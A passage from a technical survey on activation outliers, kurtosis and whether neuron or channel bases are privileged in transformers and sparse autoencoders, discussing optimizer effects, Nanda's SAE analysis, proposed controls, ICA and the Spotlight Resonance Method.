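Whether an optimizer respects rotations doesn't explain all the results. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with a range of optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo had the highest, even though both rescale whole matrices rather than individual weights. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer.

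Although high kurtosis is a sign of a privileged basis, they also found that it did not predict how much accuracy a model lost from rounding to 4-bit numbers. Among models with at least 350 million parameters, the Shampoo models generally lost the least accuracy, despite having the largest outliers.

There is no usable comparison of Muon and Adam for fine-tuning yet. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) originally reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that models fine-tuned with Muon tolerated 4-bit conversion better than those fine-tuned with Adam. They later discovered that their software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and warned readers not to rely on the result.

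### How residual additions preserve outliers

Residual additions also help outliers persist, because a large value stays in its channel unless a later block cancels it. In May 2026, Ji and colleagues analysed how these additions affect excess kurtosis. Dense mixing alone shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of roughly d, but if a layer adds the mixture to the old vector, it stays at about the same order of magnitude.

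As a simplified example, suppose the channels have an excess kurtosis of 100, and a block adds independent Gaussian values with a tenth of their variance. The variance grows by a factor of 1.1, so excess kurtosis is divided by 1.1², falling to about 83. Dense mixing without the addition would reduce it from 100 to about 0.08 in a stream of 1,280 channels.

Residual additions can preserve an outlier in this way, but they don't explain where it came from, since a sum of independent Gaussian vectors has no excess kurtosis.

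Ji and colleagues also trained 24-layer models. In models with residual additions, excess kurtosis grew throughout training with AdamW, and grew less but remained high with a variant of Shampoo. It stayed close to zero in a model without residual additions, trained with the same Shampoo variant and orthogonal starting weights. That model had an average accuracy of 43.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for the residual model trained with the same optimizer.

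Their analysis predicts that residual models will have non-Gaussian activations under either type of optimizer. The models of Park and colleagues are a counterexample, since they kept their residual additions and still had an excess kurtosis of 0.04. The additions make outliers persist, but training can prevent outliers from forming.

### Size and structure

A high mean kurtosis doesn't show whether the same channels are large for every token. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, therefore measured the size and structure of outliers separately, using excess kurtosis for size. To measure structure, Vemula averaged each channel's magnitude over tokens and divided the largest of these averages by their median. This ratio is high only if particular channels are persistently large.

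The experiment tested whether outliers arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final output. Vemula split it into a scratch stream that blocks can overwrite and a protected stream that they can only add to. The model makes its predictions from the protected stream. The ratio was 28.3 in a standard 290-million-parameter model and 7.0 in the protected stream, but the outlier remained, and was now 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, compared with 1.0 in the standard model. Training included a light penalty for writing to the protected stream, and making it six times stronger raised the first-token figure from 3.4 to 4.7.

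Vemula concludes that outliers probably serve a function, since the model rebuilt one in the stream that was meant to be free of them. The evidence is limited. Each configuration was trained only once, and always with the same optimizer, so the experiment can't distinguish outliers that serve a function from outliers caused by an optimizer's bias toward certain axes. The design may also have helped the outlier spread. It appeared in channel 22 of both streams, and the map that copies the scratch stream into the protected one starts as the identity, which sends channel 22 to channel 22.

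Park and colleagues found that attention heads in their outlier-free model still concentrated on the first tokens, a behaviour often linked to outliers. The large values behind it were spread over many channels rather than a few.

### Outlier channels and feature directions

Outlier channels show that some axes of the residual stream are special, but they are weak evidence of where most features point. In the earlier example with 1,280 channels, one large channel gave a κ of about 74. The other 1,279 could still hold a sum of features in random directions, and deleting the large channel would bring κ back to about 3.

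Many outliers may not represent features. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same channels are large whatever the input, and they suspect that these are meaningless artefacts of the optimizer. A value that never changes can't show whether the input is French or code. It can still matter to the computation as a constant offset, which would fit Dettmers and colleagues' finding that deleting outlier channels damages the model. An SAE can capture such an offset in its learned constant b instead of using a feature.

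Some large channels do carry information that varies with the input. In one GPT-2-scale model with 768 channels, three had unusually large average activations just before the final prediction. Activating only the largest makes the model predict tokens roughly according to their frequency in the training text, which is a sensible guess in the absence of other information. Some MLP neurons make the prediction more or less confident by writing to this channel. In this model, a recognisable property, uncertainty, lies mostly along a few axes, but it is only one of the many directions in the stream.

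These measurements also cover residual stream channels, so they don't carry over to the neurons in the MLP's hidden layer. In either space, an activation vector is a sum, and its largest components dominate its kurtosis. Finding out how individual features are oriented requires computing the kurtosis of each feature's direction separately.

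## Kurtosis of sparse autoencoder features in the neuron basis

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, computed the kurtosis of individual SAE features in the hidden layer of a small language model. Nearly all the features had a higher kurtosis than random directions, but most were still spread over many neurons.

Nanda found this surprising. Only a few neurons fire on any given input, so he had expected many features to lie on one neuron or a small group. The computation of such features is also easier to understand. A neuron that detects French can add up pieces of evidence and fire once the total passes a threshold, and a few neurons can do this together. He had no similar explanation for how a nonlinearity would compute a feature that uses hundreds of neurons.

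### The model and the dictionary

The model has one transformer layer with 512 residual stream channels and 2,048 GELU neurons. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features, eight per neuron, on 2 billion tokens of hidden-layer activations.

To check the SAE's quality, he replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured the model's prediction loss. Setting the MLP's activations to zero increases the loss, and the reconstructions avoided 92% of that increase. Using the average activation for every token avoided only 25%.

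About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and Nanda left these out of his analysis of neuron sparsity. Removing them lowered the 92% figure only to 91%, and their encoder vectors were nearly identical. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, by Templeton, Batson and Henighan, describes the same problem in very wide SAEs, where rarely active features take up most of the dictionary. The comparable group made up only 7% of one of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, and Nanda suspected that his simpler method of resetting inactive features explained the difference. His neuron sparsity results therefore cover about 6,600 of the 16,384 features.

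### Decoder vectors and encoder vectors

Nanda analysed the decoder vectors because he expected them to be closer to the features' true directions than the encoder vectors, which also have to avoid interference from other features. The choice matters because the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5, although a smaller cluster of features had similarities of about 0.75. At a similarity of 0.5, a feature whose decoder vector lies exactly along one neuron has only 25% (0.5²) of its encoder vector's squared length on that neuron.

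An encoder can detect a feature well even if its vector has a low cosine similarity with the decoder vector. To recover the feature's strength, the encoder vector needs a dot product of about 1 with the decoder vector, and adding a component at right angles to the decoder vector doesn't change this product. A commenter who examined Nanda's SAE found that the dot products for frequently active features were indeed close to 1. If the cosine similarity of such a feature is 0.5, the lengths of its two vectors must multiply to about 2. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes every feature's dot product at 1 but lets the encoder vector point in a different direction from the decoder vector.

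### How many neurons each feature uses

For each decoder vector, Nanda calculated the share of squared length in the largest neuron component and the share in the next nine largest. He plotted the two shares against each other, found two or three rough clusters, and separated them with simple cut-offs.

| Class | Rule | Share of features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | over 35% on the top neuron, under 10% on the next nine | 3.9% | 260 |
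| Roughly ten neurons | all remaining features | 4.0% | 260 |
| Dense | under 35% on the top ten neurons together | 92.1% | 6,000 |

These class names are approximate. A "one neuron" feature can have almost two thirds of its squared length on other neurons. A feature with 80% of its squared length on its top neuron and 12% on the next nine counts as "roughly ten neurons", although one neuron dominates it. A random direction has about 5% of its squared length on its top ten neurons, and a dense feature can be anywhere from that concentrated to seven times as concentrated.

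Even with these generous rules, the layer of 2,048 neurons had only about 260 one-neuron features, so at most roughly one neuron in eight had such a feature.

### Why dense features can have high kurtosis

Nanda next computed the excess kurtosis of each decoder vector and compared the results with those of random Gaussian vectors. Nearly all the features scored above the Gaussian baseline, and the highest reached about 1,700. He concluded that the neuron basis is privileged for almost all features, even though most are not neuron-sparse.

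The highest values come from features that are almost single neurons. An excess kurtosis of 1,700 is a kurtosis of 1,703. For a vector with a share s on one neuron and a Gaussian background, the earlier formula gives

2,048s² + 3(1 − s)² = 1,703

The second term is tiny, so s is about √(1,703/2,048), or 91%. This estimate hardly depends on assuming a Gaussian background. Even if all the remaining squared length were on a second neuron, the top neuron would still have 90.7% of the total.

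A feature can exceed the random baseline with far less of its squared length on one neuron than the 35% Nanda's one-neuron class requires. In a layer of this width, random directions usually have an excess kurtosis within about 0.2 of zero. Putting 1.5% of a vector's squared length on one neuron raises its excess kurtosis to around 0.4. A feature with between 1.5% and 35% on one neuron can be both dense and clearly non-random. The table shows how Nanda's rules would classify some example vectors.

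| Decoder vector | Top neuron | Next nine | Class | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.6% | 4% | dense | 0 |
| 5% on one neuron, the rest Gaussian | 5% | 4% | dense | 5 |
| 20% spread evenly over ten neurons, the rest Gaussian | 2% | 18% | dense | 7 |
| 32% on one neuron, the rest Gaussian | 32% | 3% | dense | 208 |
| Ten neurons with equal weights | 10% | 90% | roughly ten neurons | 202 |
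| 80% on one neuron, 12% on the next nine, the rest Gaussian | 80% | 12% | roughly ten neurons | 1,311 |
| 91% on one neuron, the rest Gaussian | 91% | 0.4% | one neuron | 1,693 |

The dense vector with 32% on one neuron has a higher kurtosis than the vector that lies entirely on ten neurons, because taking fourth powers gives one fairly strong entry more weight than ten moderate ones combined.

Nanda presented the kurtosis values as a distribution rather than an average. The one-neuron features each have an excess kurtosis of nearly 250 or more, so they would raise an average by almost 10 even if all the other features were random directions. The shift in almost the whole distribution is stronger evidence than a high average, although kurtosis can be high for reasons other than features aligning with neurons.

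### Possible errors in the learned directions

Nanda reported a bug in his training code. The code was supposed to keep each decoder vector at length 1, but it only removed the part of the gradient that pointed along the vector and never reset the length. A step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer, so the lengths could drift.

Kurtosis and shares of squared length don't depend on a vector's length, so the bug can't have distorted them directly. But it could have affected which features the SAE learned, because features with longer decoder vectors receive a lower sparsity penalty.

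A more serious possibility is that the SAE adds noise, which makes the learned features use more neurons than the true ones. Nanda couldn't rule this out, but the noise would have to be large to explain the dense class. If a feature's true direction is a single neuron but its decoder vector is dense, noise must make up about two thirds of the vector's squared length, and the vector's cosine similarity with the true direction must be below 0.6.

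The dense vectors are at least not independent random directions. Another commenter compared the decoder vectors of Nanda's frequently active features with each other and found that their cosine similarities had a variance of 0.002, about four times the value for random directions. The difference remained without the neuron-sparse features. But noise can also have structure, for example if it falls mostly in directions along which the activations vary a lot.

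Experiments with transcoders suggest that the noise could be substantial. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared trained encoder vectors with their random starting values in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Among features that didn't match a single neuron, the median cosine similarity was 0.48, so a typical feature kept about 23% of its squared length along its random starting direction. For features that did match a neuron, the median was close to zero. With a different training method, most active features moved far from their starting values whether or not they matched a neuron, so the amount of leftover noise seems to depend on training.

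They also tried starting the encoder vectors near the input directions of neurons. After training, 93% of the features had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron's output vector, compared with 12% after a random start. The reconstruction error was similar, so two dictionaries can describe a layer about equally well while differing greatly in how closely they align with neurons. Nanda's 92.1% might partly reflect the random start of his SAE, though nobody appears to have run this experiment on an SAE like his.

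A feature could also look dense partly because its decoder vector has components that don't affect the model's predictions. The MLP's output matrix maps 2,048 neurons to 512 channels, so at least 1,536 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on later computation. Nanda found that a significant fraction of each decoder vector lay in these dimensions.

He didn't test whether neuron-sparse features are easier to interpret. Of the first eight frequently active features he inspected, six seemed interpretable. One responded to headlines and text in title case, and a single neuron dominated it. Another responded to phrases such as "and I" and raised the probability of the ending "'ll". Some fairly dense features were also interpretable, but the sample is far too small to compare them with the sparse ones.

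### Later measurements in larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the kurtosis measurement on SAEs trained on the hidden layer of a deeper or gated model. The closest evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who used cosine similarity instead. The share of a vector's squared length on one neuron is the square of its cosine similarity with that neuron's axis, so Nanda's cut-off of 35% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.59.

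One of their tests used two SAEs trained on the output of the same MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 features and different random starting values. Nanda had suggested training on the output because it leaves out the dimensions with no effect on the model. The output's coordinates are channels rather than neurons, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared each feature with the vectors that individual neurons write to the output.

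About 4.4% of the features had encoder and decoder vectors that both matched the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This looks close to Nanda's 3.9%, but the two percentages describe very different dictionaries. The Gemma layer has 10,240 neurons, and 4.4% of its dictionary is about 11,500 features, or slightly more than one per neuron. Nanda found about one for every eight neurons. (The criteria also differ, since his rule ignored the encoder vectors.)

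Such percentages depend heavily on dictionary size. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several widths on the same Gemma layer and counted features whose encoder and decoder vectors matched a neuron at 0.7 or above. A dictionary of about 32,000 features contained 8,100 of them, or 25%. A dictionary of about a million contained 11,500, or roughly 1%. Once most neurons had a matching feature, the number of matches grew slowly while the number of other features kept rising. A finding that 92% of features are dense therefore doesn't mean that 92% of the layer's computation is dense.

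In the SAEs trained on the MLP's output, the matching features made up only 4.4% of the dictionary but accounted for 19.2% of all feature activity. Their median firing rate was 14 times that of the other features. Nanda counted each feature once, however often it fired. If his one-neuron features were also unusually active, dense features would account for less than 92.1% of the activity in his SAE.

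Comparing the two SAEs also gives some evidence about which features are noise. Of the features in one SAE that matched a neuron, 83.4% had a close counterpart in the other SAE, compared with only 1.2% of those that did not match a neuron. A direction that appears in only one training run is weak evidence about the model, so the orientation of the unmatched features may depend more on the SAE than on the layer it was trained on. This result comes from one layer and one type of SAE. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that another type of transcoder learned many features that recurred across runs without matching any neuron.

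### Do features in the residual stream follow outlier channels?

The same test could show whether SAE features in the residual stream lie along its outlier channels. The write-up of the TinyStories experiment comparing Adam with SGD briefly mentions early evidence that they do, but includes no data for it. No one appears to have published the distribution of kurtosis for the decoder vectors of a residual stream SAE. Three related studies offer only indirect evidence.

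Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, trained an SAE on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B alongside a 24-dimensional linear component. The component captured the stream's outlier channels and the directions in which activations varied most. Adding it reduced the number of SAE features that fired very frequently by up to 84%. This suggests that many of these features in ordinary SAEs represent outlier channels, high-variance directions or both. It doesn't show that any one feature aligns with a single channel, because several features can jointly represent a channel without any of them aligning with it.

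Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also studied features that fire very often. They call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, regardless of how many neurons it uses. Dense features often came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder vectors, so a pair could represent positive and negative values along one line. One pair largely reconstructed the direction of greatest variance in the activations. That direction might coincide with an outlier channel if the channel's value varies a lot from token to token, but a channel with a large constant value adds no variance.

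Constant outliers can also make an SAE feature fire on every token or on none. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a channel that is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on that channel adds 10 to the feature's input on every token, so the feature always fires. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the feature never fires. Only features with a weight near zero on that channel can respond to differences between tokens.

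They measured the problem as the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, including models of images, proteins and DNA, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features whose input was always negative at the start of training. Subtracting the average activation before training kept outliers from causing dead features.

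Training an SAE without subtracting the average activation can mislead a search for features aligned with outlier channels. At the start of training, the features that can fire are mostly those with positive encoder weights on the constant channels. Their encoder vectors could keep some of that alignment after training, even if the model stores no information in those channels. A convincing test would subtract the average first, compute the kurtosis of each decoder vector, and check whether the largest entries fall on the known outlier channels.

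## What a kurtosis value leaves undecided

Features that lie along neurons raise kurtosis above 3, but so do differences in scale between neurons, the nonlinearity and possibly the SAE's own training. Kurtosis can also stay at 3 when every feature has its own neuron.

### High kurtosis without aligned features

Suppose a tenth of the neurons have three times the scale of the rest, and a feature's weights are otherwise Gaussian. If the smaller scale is 1, the average squared weight is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 9 = 1.8. The average fourth power is 3 · (0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 81) = 27, so

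κ = 27 / 1.8² ≈ 8.3

In a layer of 2,048 neurons, about 205 have the larger scale, and they account for half of the squared length. Every feature uses all 205, so no feature is close to a single neuron. A smoother spread of scales has the same effect. If the logarithms of the scales are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of the neurons are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical scale, and κ is about 8.2.

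The neuron basis is privileged in these examples, but the features don't align with it. Randomly rotating the vectors can't show whether features align with the basis, because κ falls to 3 whether they do or not. Checking which neurons have the largest weights is more informative. Differences in scale raise the kurtosis of all the features by a similar amount and put their largest weights on the same group of neurons, whereas features that each lie along a neuron have their largest weights on different neurons. Mild differences in scale couldn't explain Nanda's highest values, near 1,700, but they might explain many of the values slightly above the random baseline.

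A ReLU also raises kurtosis before any learning. If its inputs are standard Gaussian values, half of its outputs are zero. The outputs have an average square of 0.5 and an average fourth power of 1.5, so κ = 1.5 / 0.5² = 6, or 5.4 with the mean subtracted. The activation vectors of an untrained layer can therefore pass the test for a privileged basis. The ReLU does act along the neuron axes, so that result is correct, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything.

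An SAE could pass this effect on to its features. A decoder vector that copied one activation vector from the untrained layer would have a κ of 6, or 5.4 if the SAE's offset had removed the average activation. The effect is larger when neurons fire less often. If each neuron fires independently on a tenth of tokens, always at the same strength, a typical activation vector has a κ of about 10, whatever the neurons represent.

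### Low kurtosis despite special axes

Suppose every neuron represents exactly one feature, and the features' strengths on each token are independent Gaussian values with equal variance. The activation vector then has an expected kurtosis of about 3 and the same distribution after any rotation. This is the extreme case of the exception that Elhage and colleagues noted. It can't occur directly after a ReLU, which produces no negative values, but it could occur in the residual stream.

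Sparse features can also give a low kurtosis if many are active at once. Suppose each feature has equal weights of random sign on k randomly chosen neurons, and n features are active at equal strength. The excess kurtosis of their sum is the excess kurtosis of one feature divided by n, so

κ ≈ 3 + (d/k − 3)/n

With d = 2,048 and k = 10, the kurtosis is 205 for one active feature, 23 for ten, 5.0 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

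Both problems affect activation vectors. If the SAE has found the right directions, testing each decoder vector separately avoids them, because a decoder vector's κ doesn't depend on how the feature's strength varies or how many other features are active.

As the worked cases showed, a decoder vector with equal weights on a third of the neurons has a κ of 3, and one with equal weights on more of them has a lower κ. Random rotations would raise the lower values to about 3, so a kurtosis reliably below 3 is also evidence of a privileged basis. This could happen in a layer with the tanh nonlinearity, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1. High and low values can also cancel in an average. If half the vectors have a κ of 5 and half have a κ of 1, the mean is 3, even though none of them has a typical value for a random direction.

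Averaging kurtosis over tokens also adds little certainty if the same direction dominates all of them, because they share its chance deviation from 3. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, that deviation is typically about 0.09. If the shared direction accounts for 90% of every token's squared length and the rest is Gaussian, each token's kurtosis includes 0.9², or 81%, of the deviation. A million tokens are then only about as informative as 1.5 independent random directions. If the shared direction accounted for half of the squared length, they would be about as informative as 16.

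This error is too small to matter for the residual stream, where kurtosis is often above 100. It matters for values near 3, where a mean kurtosis of 3.08 over a million tokens might look highly significant. Similarly, if one outlier channel dominates every token, a million high values are evidence about only one direction.

### Alignment that comes from training the SAE

An SAE's loss has no preferred axes, and neither does plain gradient descent. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls this property of an optimizer *rotation equivariance*. Starting weights usually favour no direction, so if an SAE trained with plain gradient descent has features along neurons, the alignment must come from the activations.

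Adam has this symmetry only for rotations that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. An SAE trained with Adam might therefore align with neurons even if the activations did not favor the neuron basis.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) showed that this kind of asymmetry can change the solution an optimizer reaches. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements by writing it as a product of two factors. Rotating both factors together leaves the product unchanged. Four of the nine optimizers preserved this symmetry: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one rescaling factor for all weights. The other five, including ordinary Adam, did not. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, every run of the first four recovered the matrix more accurately than any run of the other five. The relative error fell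 from 0.57 to 0.20 as Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate rescaling factors with a shared one.

Singh rotated the inner dimension that the two factors share, whereas for an SAE the question is about rotating the input. The algebra is the same, because both rotations multiply a gradient matrix by a rotation matrix on one side. The experiment doesn't show whether Adam would make an SAE's features more or less aligned with neurons. Adam's first step changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, and a decoder vector made only of such changes would have a κ of 1. Over a longer run, Adam's separate rescaling of each weight could have a different effect, as it seems to in language models, where Adam contributes to high kurtosis.

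One control is to train the SAE on rotated activations:

1. Apply a fixed random rotation Q to all the activation vectors.
2. Train the SAE with Adam on the rotated vectors.
3. Compute the kurtosis of each decoder vector in these rotated coordinates.
4. Multiply the decoder vectors by Qᵀ to return them to the neuron basis, and compute kurtosis again.

Kurtosis should be high in the neuron basis and about 3 in the rotated coordinates if the alignment comes from the activations, and the reverse if it comes from Adam. Elhage and colleagues ran a similar experiment on whole transformers by separating the coordinates of the residual stream from those of the blocks, but no one appears to have done this with an SAE.

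Another option is to train the SAE with an optimizer that has no preferred axes. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (Ling, Sharp and Jacobson, 2022) modifies Adam so that all the entries of a vector share one rescaling factor. The modified optimizer converged at least as fast as Adam on the paper's geometry and machine learning problems. An SAE could use one such factor for each encoder vector and one for each decoder vector.

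Even plain gradient descent may be practical. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) reports 24 training runs of a model related to SAEs, split between stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Adam reached a loss almost 50% lower at the highest learning rate, but the features were of comparable quality. Equally good features can still differ in how they line up with the axes, so someone would also need to compare their kurtosis.

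The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares the residual streams of two-layer transformers with 104,000 parameters, trained on a bracket-matching task from different random seeds. The rotation relating one model's residual stream to another's was statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. If the features had all lain along single channels, the rotation would have mostly reordered the channels and flipped their signs. This result indirectly suggests that, at least in these tiny models, the features don't all lie along single channels.

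### Controls for scale and for untrained networks

A researcher can test whether differences in scale between neurons explain a high kurtosis by dividing each neuron's weights by their root mean square across features, then recomputing κ for each feature. In the example with two scales, this lowers κ from 8.3 to 3.

However, rescaling can create alignment where there was almost none. Suppose only one of 6,600 features uses a particular neuron. Dividing by the neuron's root mean square weight turns that feature's weight into √6,600, or about 81, however small it was, while typical weights on other neurons become about 1. The neuron then accounts for about 76% of the feature's squared length. It would be safer to leave out neurons that very few features use.

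Shuffling tests whether large weights combine in particular ways within features. It randomly reassigns each neuron's weights among the features, separately for each neuron. Each neuron keeps its scale and its mixture of large and small weights, but the groupings across neurons disappear. In the example with two scales, κ stays at 8.3. A feature spread evenly over ten neurons has a κ of 205 before shuffling, but if one of its large weights lands in an otherwise ordinary dense feature, that feature has a κ of only about 19.

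Shuffling is less useful for features concentrated on a single neuron. Suppose a feature has 91% of its squared length on one neuron, giving a κ of about 1,700. After the shuffle, the large weight sits among dense weights from other features, and the result still has a κ of about 465. A high value after shuffling therefore doesn't rule out alignment.

The broadest control is to train an SAE on a model with random weights, which separates what the language model has learned from what the architecture and the SAE produce on their own. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used both the models' original starting weights and new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version,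 they kept the trained matrices that convert between tokens and vectors.

They scored each feature by having a language model write an explanation of it and then use that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In many settings, random models scored close to trained ones. Both scored far above a control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was wider for smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models.

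In random models, each feature tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and this changed little with depth, whereas in trained models the features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues also found in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its output easier to describe with a few active features, even when its input is Gaussian. An SAE can therefore find sparse structure that didn't come from training.

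The equivalent experiment for kurtosis would be to train an SAE on the hidden layer of a random model, since the residual stream has no neurons. Because the ReLU alone gives activation vectors a κ of about 6, its features might also score above 3. Only a clear difference between the trained and random models would show that learning had aligned features with neurons.

| Control | What it tests | Status |
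|---|---|---|
| Rotate the finished vectors | whether the score depends on the axes | Elhage and colleagues ran it on activation vectors |
| Rescale each neuron | differences in scale | proposal |
| Shuffle each neuron's weights across features | how large weights combine within features | proposal |
| Train the SAE on rotated activations | Adam's effect on the SAE | proposal for SAEs; Elhage and colleagues ran a similar test on transformers |
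| Train the SAE with a rotation-equivariant optimizer | Adam's effect on the SAE | proposal for measuring alignment |
| Train the SAE on a random model | effects that don't depend on learning | Heap and colleagues ran it for interpretability scores; a kurtosis version is a proposal |

### Searching for a basis with higher kurtosis

Comparing the neuron basis with random rotations shows whether it is unusual, but another basis might have a much higher kurtosis. In the earlier example, the French and code features lie at 45 degrees to the two neurons, and each has a κ of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts each feature on its own axis and raises κ to 2, the maximum in two dimensions.

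*Quartimax* rotation searches for such axes. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for describing many variables with a few underlying ones. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) defines the criterion that quartimax maximizes as the sum of the fourth powers of a matrix's entries. If every row of the matrix is a decoder vector of length 1, maximizing this sum over rotations also maximizes the features' mean κ. A related method called varimax is more common, but quartimax produced more interpretable results in the simulations in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025). No one appears to have published a quartimax rotation of an SAE's decoder vectors.

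A search like this needs a much higher baseline than 3. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a set of perpendicular axes can lie close to many of them. For 2,048 random directions, a standard result about random matrices gives one axis per direction, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.85 between the two. About 72% of each direction's squared length then lies on its own axis, which gives a κ of around 1,060. Even if 4,552 other random directions still have a κ of 3, the mean over all 6,600 is about 330. A basis with a mean of 300 would therefore not be evidence of structure. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing the rotation using half of the features and measuring κ on the other half, where random directions would again have a κ of about 3.

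*Independent component analysis* (ICA) searches for special axes using the activations themselves. It uses a different kind of kurtosis. The test described so far takes one vector and compares its coordinates, whereas ICA takes one direction, projects many tokens onto it and looks at the distribution of the results. It has three main steps:

1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated.
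3. Find the rotation that makes the projections onto each axis as non-Gaussian as possible.

For example, suppose each of 2,048 independent features is +1 or −1 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise. Projections onto one feature's direction have an excess kurtosis of 97. Halfway between two features, it falls to 48.5, and in a random direction, which mixes all of them, it is only about 0.14. The feature directions are therefore the most non-Gaussian axes. If the features were Gaussian, their joint distribution would be the same after any rotation, and ICA couldn't find them.

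Principal component analysis (PCA) instead looks for directions with high variance, so it couldn't find the features in this example, where every direction has the same variance. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) compares the two methods on word embeddings (vectors that represent words) and finds that ICA's axes are far more non-Gaussian than PCA's. PCA still has practical uses. *RoShift* (2026) starts from a PCA rotation and adapts it to the model's weights to make activations sparser and the model more efficient.

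ICA also works on large language models. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) applies it to Llama 3 70B and gives an example of a component related to grammar. The most detailed study so far, Liu and Han's *ICA Lens* (2026), analysed a million residual stream activations per layer from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Liu and Han first scaled every activation vector to length 1, because unusually long vectors made the search for components unstable. In some layers they still had to look for fewer components than the stream has dimensions.

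In all three models, projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE decoder vectors had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. SAEs thus find non-Gaussian directions even though their loss has no kurtosis term. But a direction can have high kurtosis across tokens while weighting every channel equally, so this result doesn't show that SAE features align with channels. Measuring the kurtosis of individual channels as well would show how close they come to the most non-Gaussian axes.

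Many of the ICA directions were interpretable. Annotators confidently labelled 127 of 150 randomly chosen components, and a second reviewer found that the evidence fully supported 121 of those labels. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. One GPT-2 component with an excess kurtosis of 298 responded to the word "after". Searching for high kurtosis may therefore favour simple patterns over ones that depend on longer context.

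ICA and SAEs didn't find the same directions. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the SAE decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity. In the random samples they labelled, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in each model, so typically only about 18% of a component's squared length lay along its closest SAE feature. ICA can't find more components than the space has dimensions, so it can't find all the features of a model that uses superposition. These experiments also don't show whether neurons are the best axes, because they used the residual stream. Running ICA on an MLP's hidden layer and comparing the results with individual neurons would be a more direct test.

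### The Spotlight Resonance Method

Bird's Spotlight Resonance Method looks at how vectors are distributed around a candidate basis, which can distinguish patterns that have the same kurtosis. It works as follows:

1. Choose two vectors from the candidate basis, such as the axes of two neurons. They define a plane.
2. Point a "spotlight" along the first vector and rotate it through a full circle in that plane.
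3. At each angle, calculate the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with the spotlight is at least ε. Bird often used ε = 0.9.
4. Repeat for the other pairs of basis vectors, and plot the fractions against the angle.

The fraction peaks when the spotlight points along a neuron's axis if activations cluster there, and when it points halfway between two neurons' axes if activations combine those neurons equally. For comparison, Bird runs the method on the basis vectors themselves, which shows where the peaks should be if every activation lies along one.

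A vector concentrated on one neuron can have the same kurtosis as a vector split between two. With 2,048 neurons, κ is 1,024 both for a vector split equally between two neurons and for one with 71% of its squared length on a single neuron and a Gaussian background. With ε = 0.8, the first vector falls inside the spotlight when it points halfway between the two axes, and the second does when it points near one axis.

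Bird trained his networks using gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, so Adam couldn't have caused the alignment he found with the nonlinearity's special directions. He also used a signed version of the method, which subtracts the fraction of vectors pointing the opposite way. In one network trained on photographs, activations for ships and aeroplanes clustered on the negative side of a direction, and those for frogs and horses on the positive side. Bird suggests that this direction represents how much sky or water is in the picture. He chose the examples by hand, and other directions showed no such pattern, so the examples don't show that most of the network works this way.

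The method would be harder to use on a language model. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, and a cosine similarity of 0.9 requires 81% of a vector's squared length to lie along the spotlight. Few activation vectors would meet that threshold if many neurons were active at once. SAE decoder vectors might be more suitable because each is meant to represent a single feature. As with kurtosis, the researcher still has to choose the candidate basis in advance.

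### Privileged subspaces

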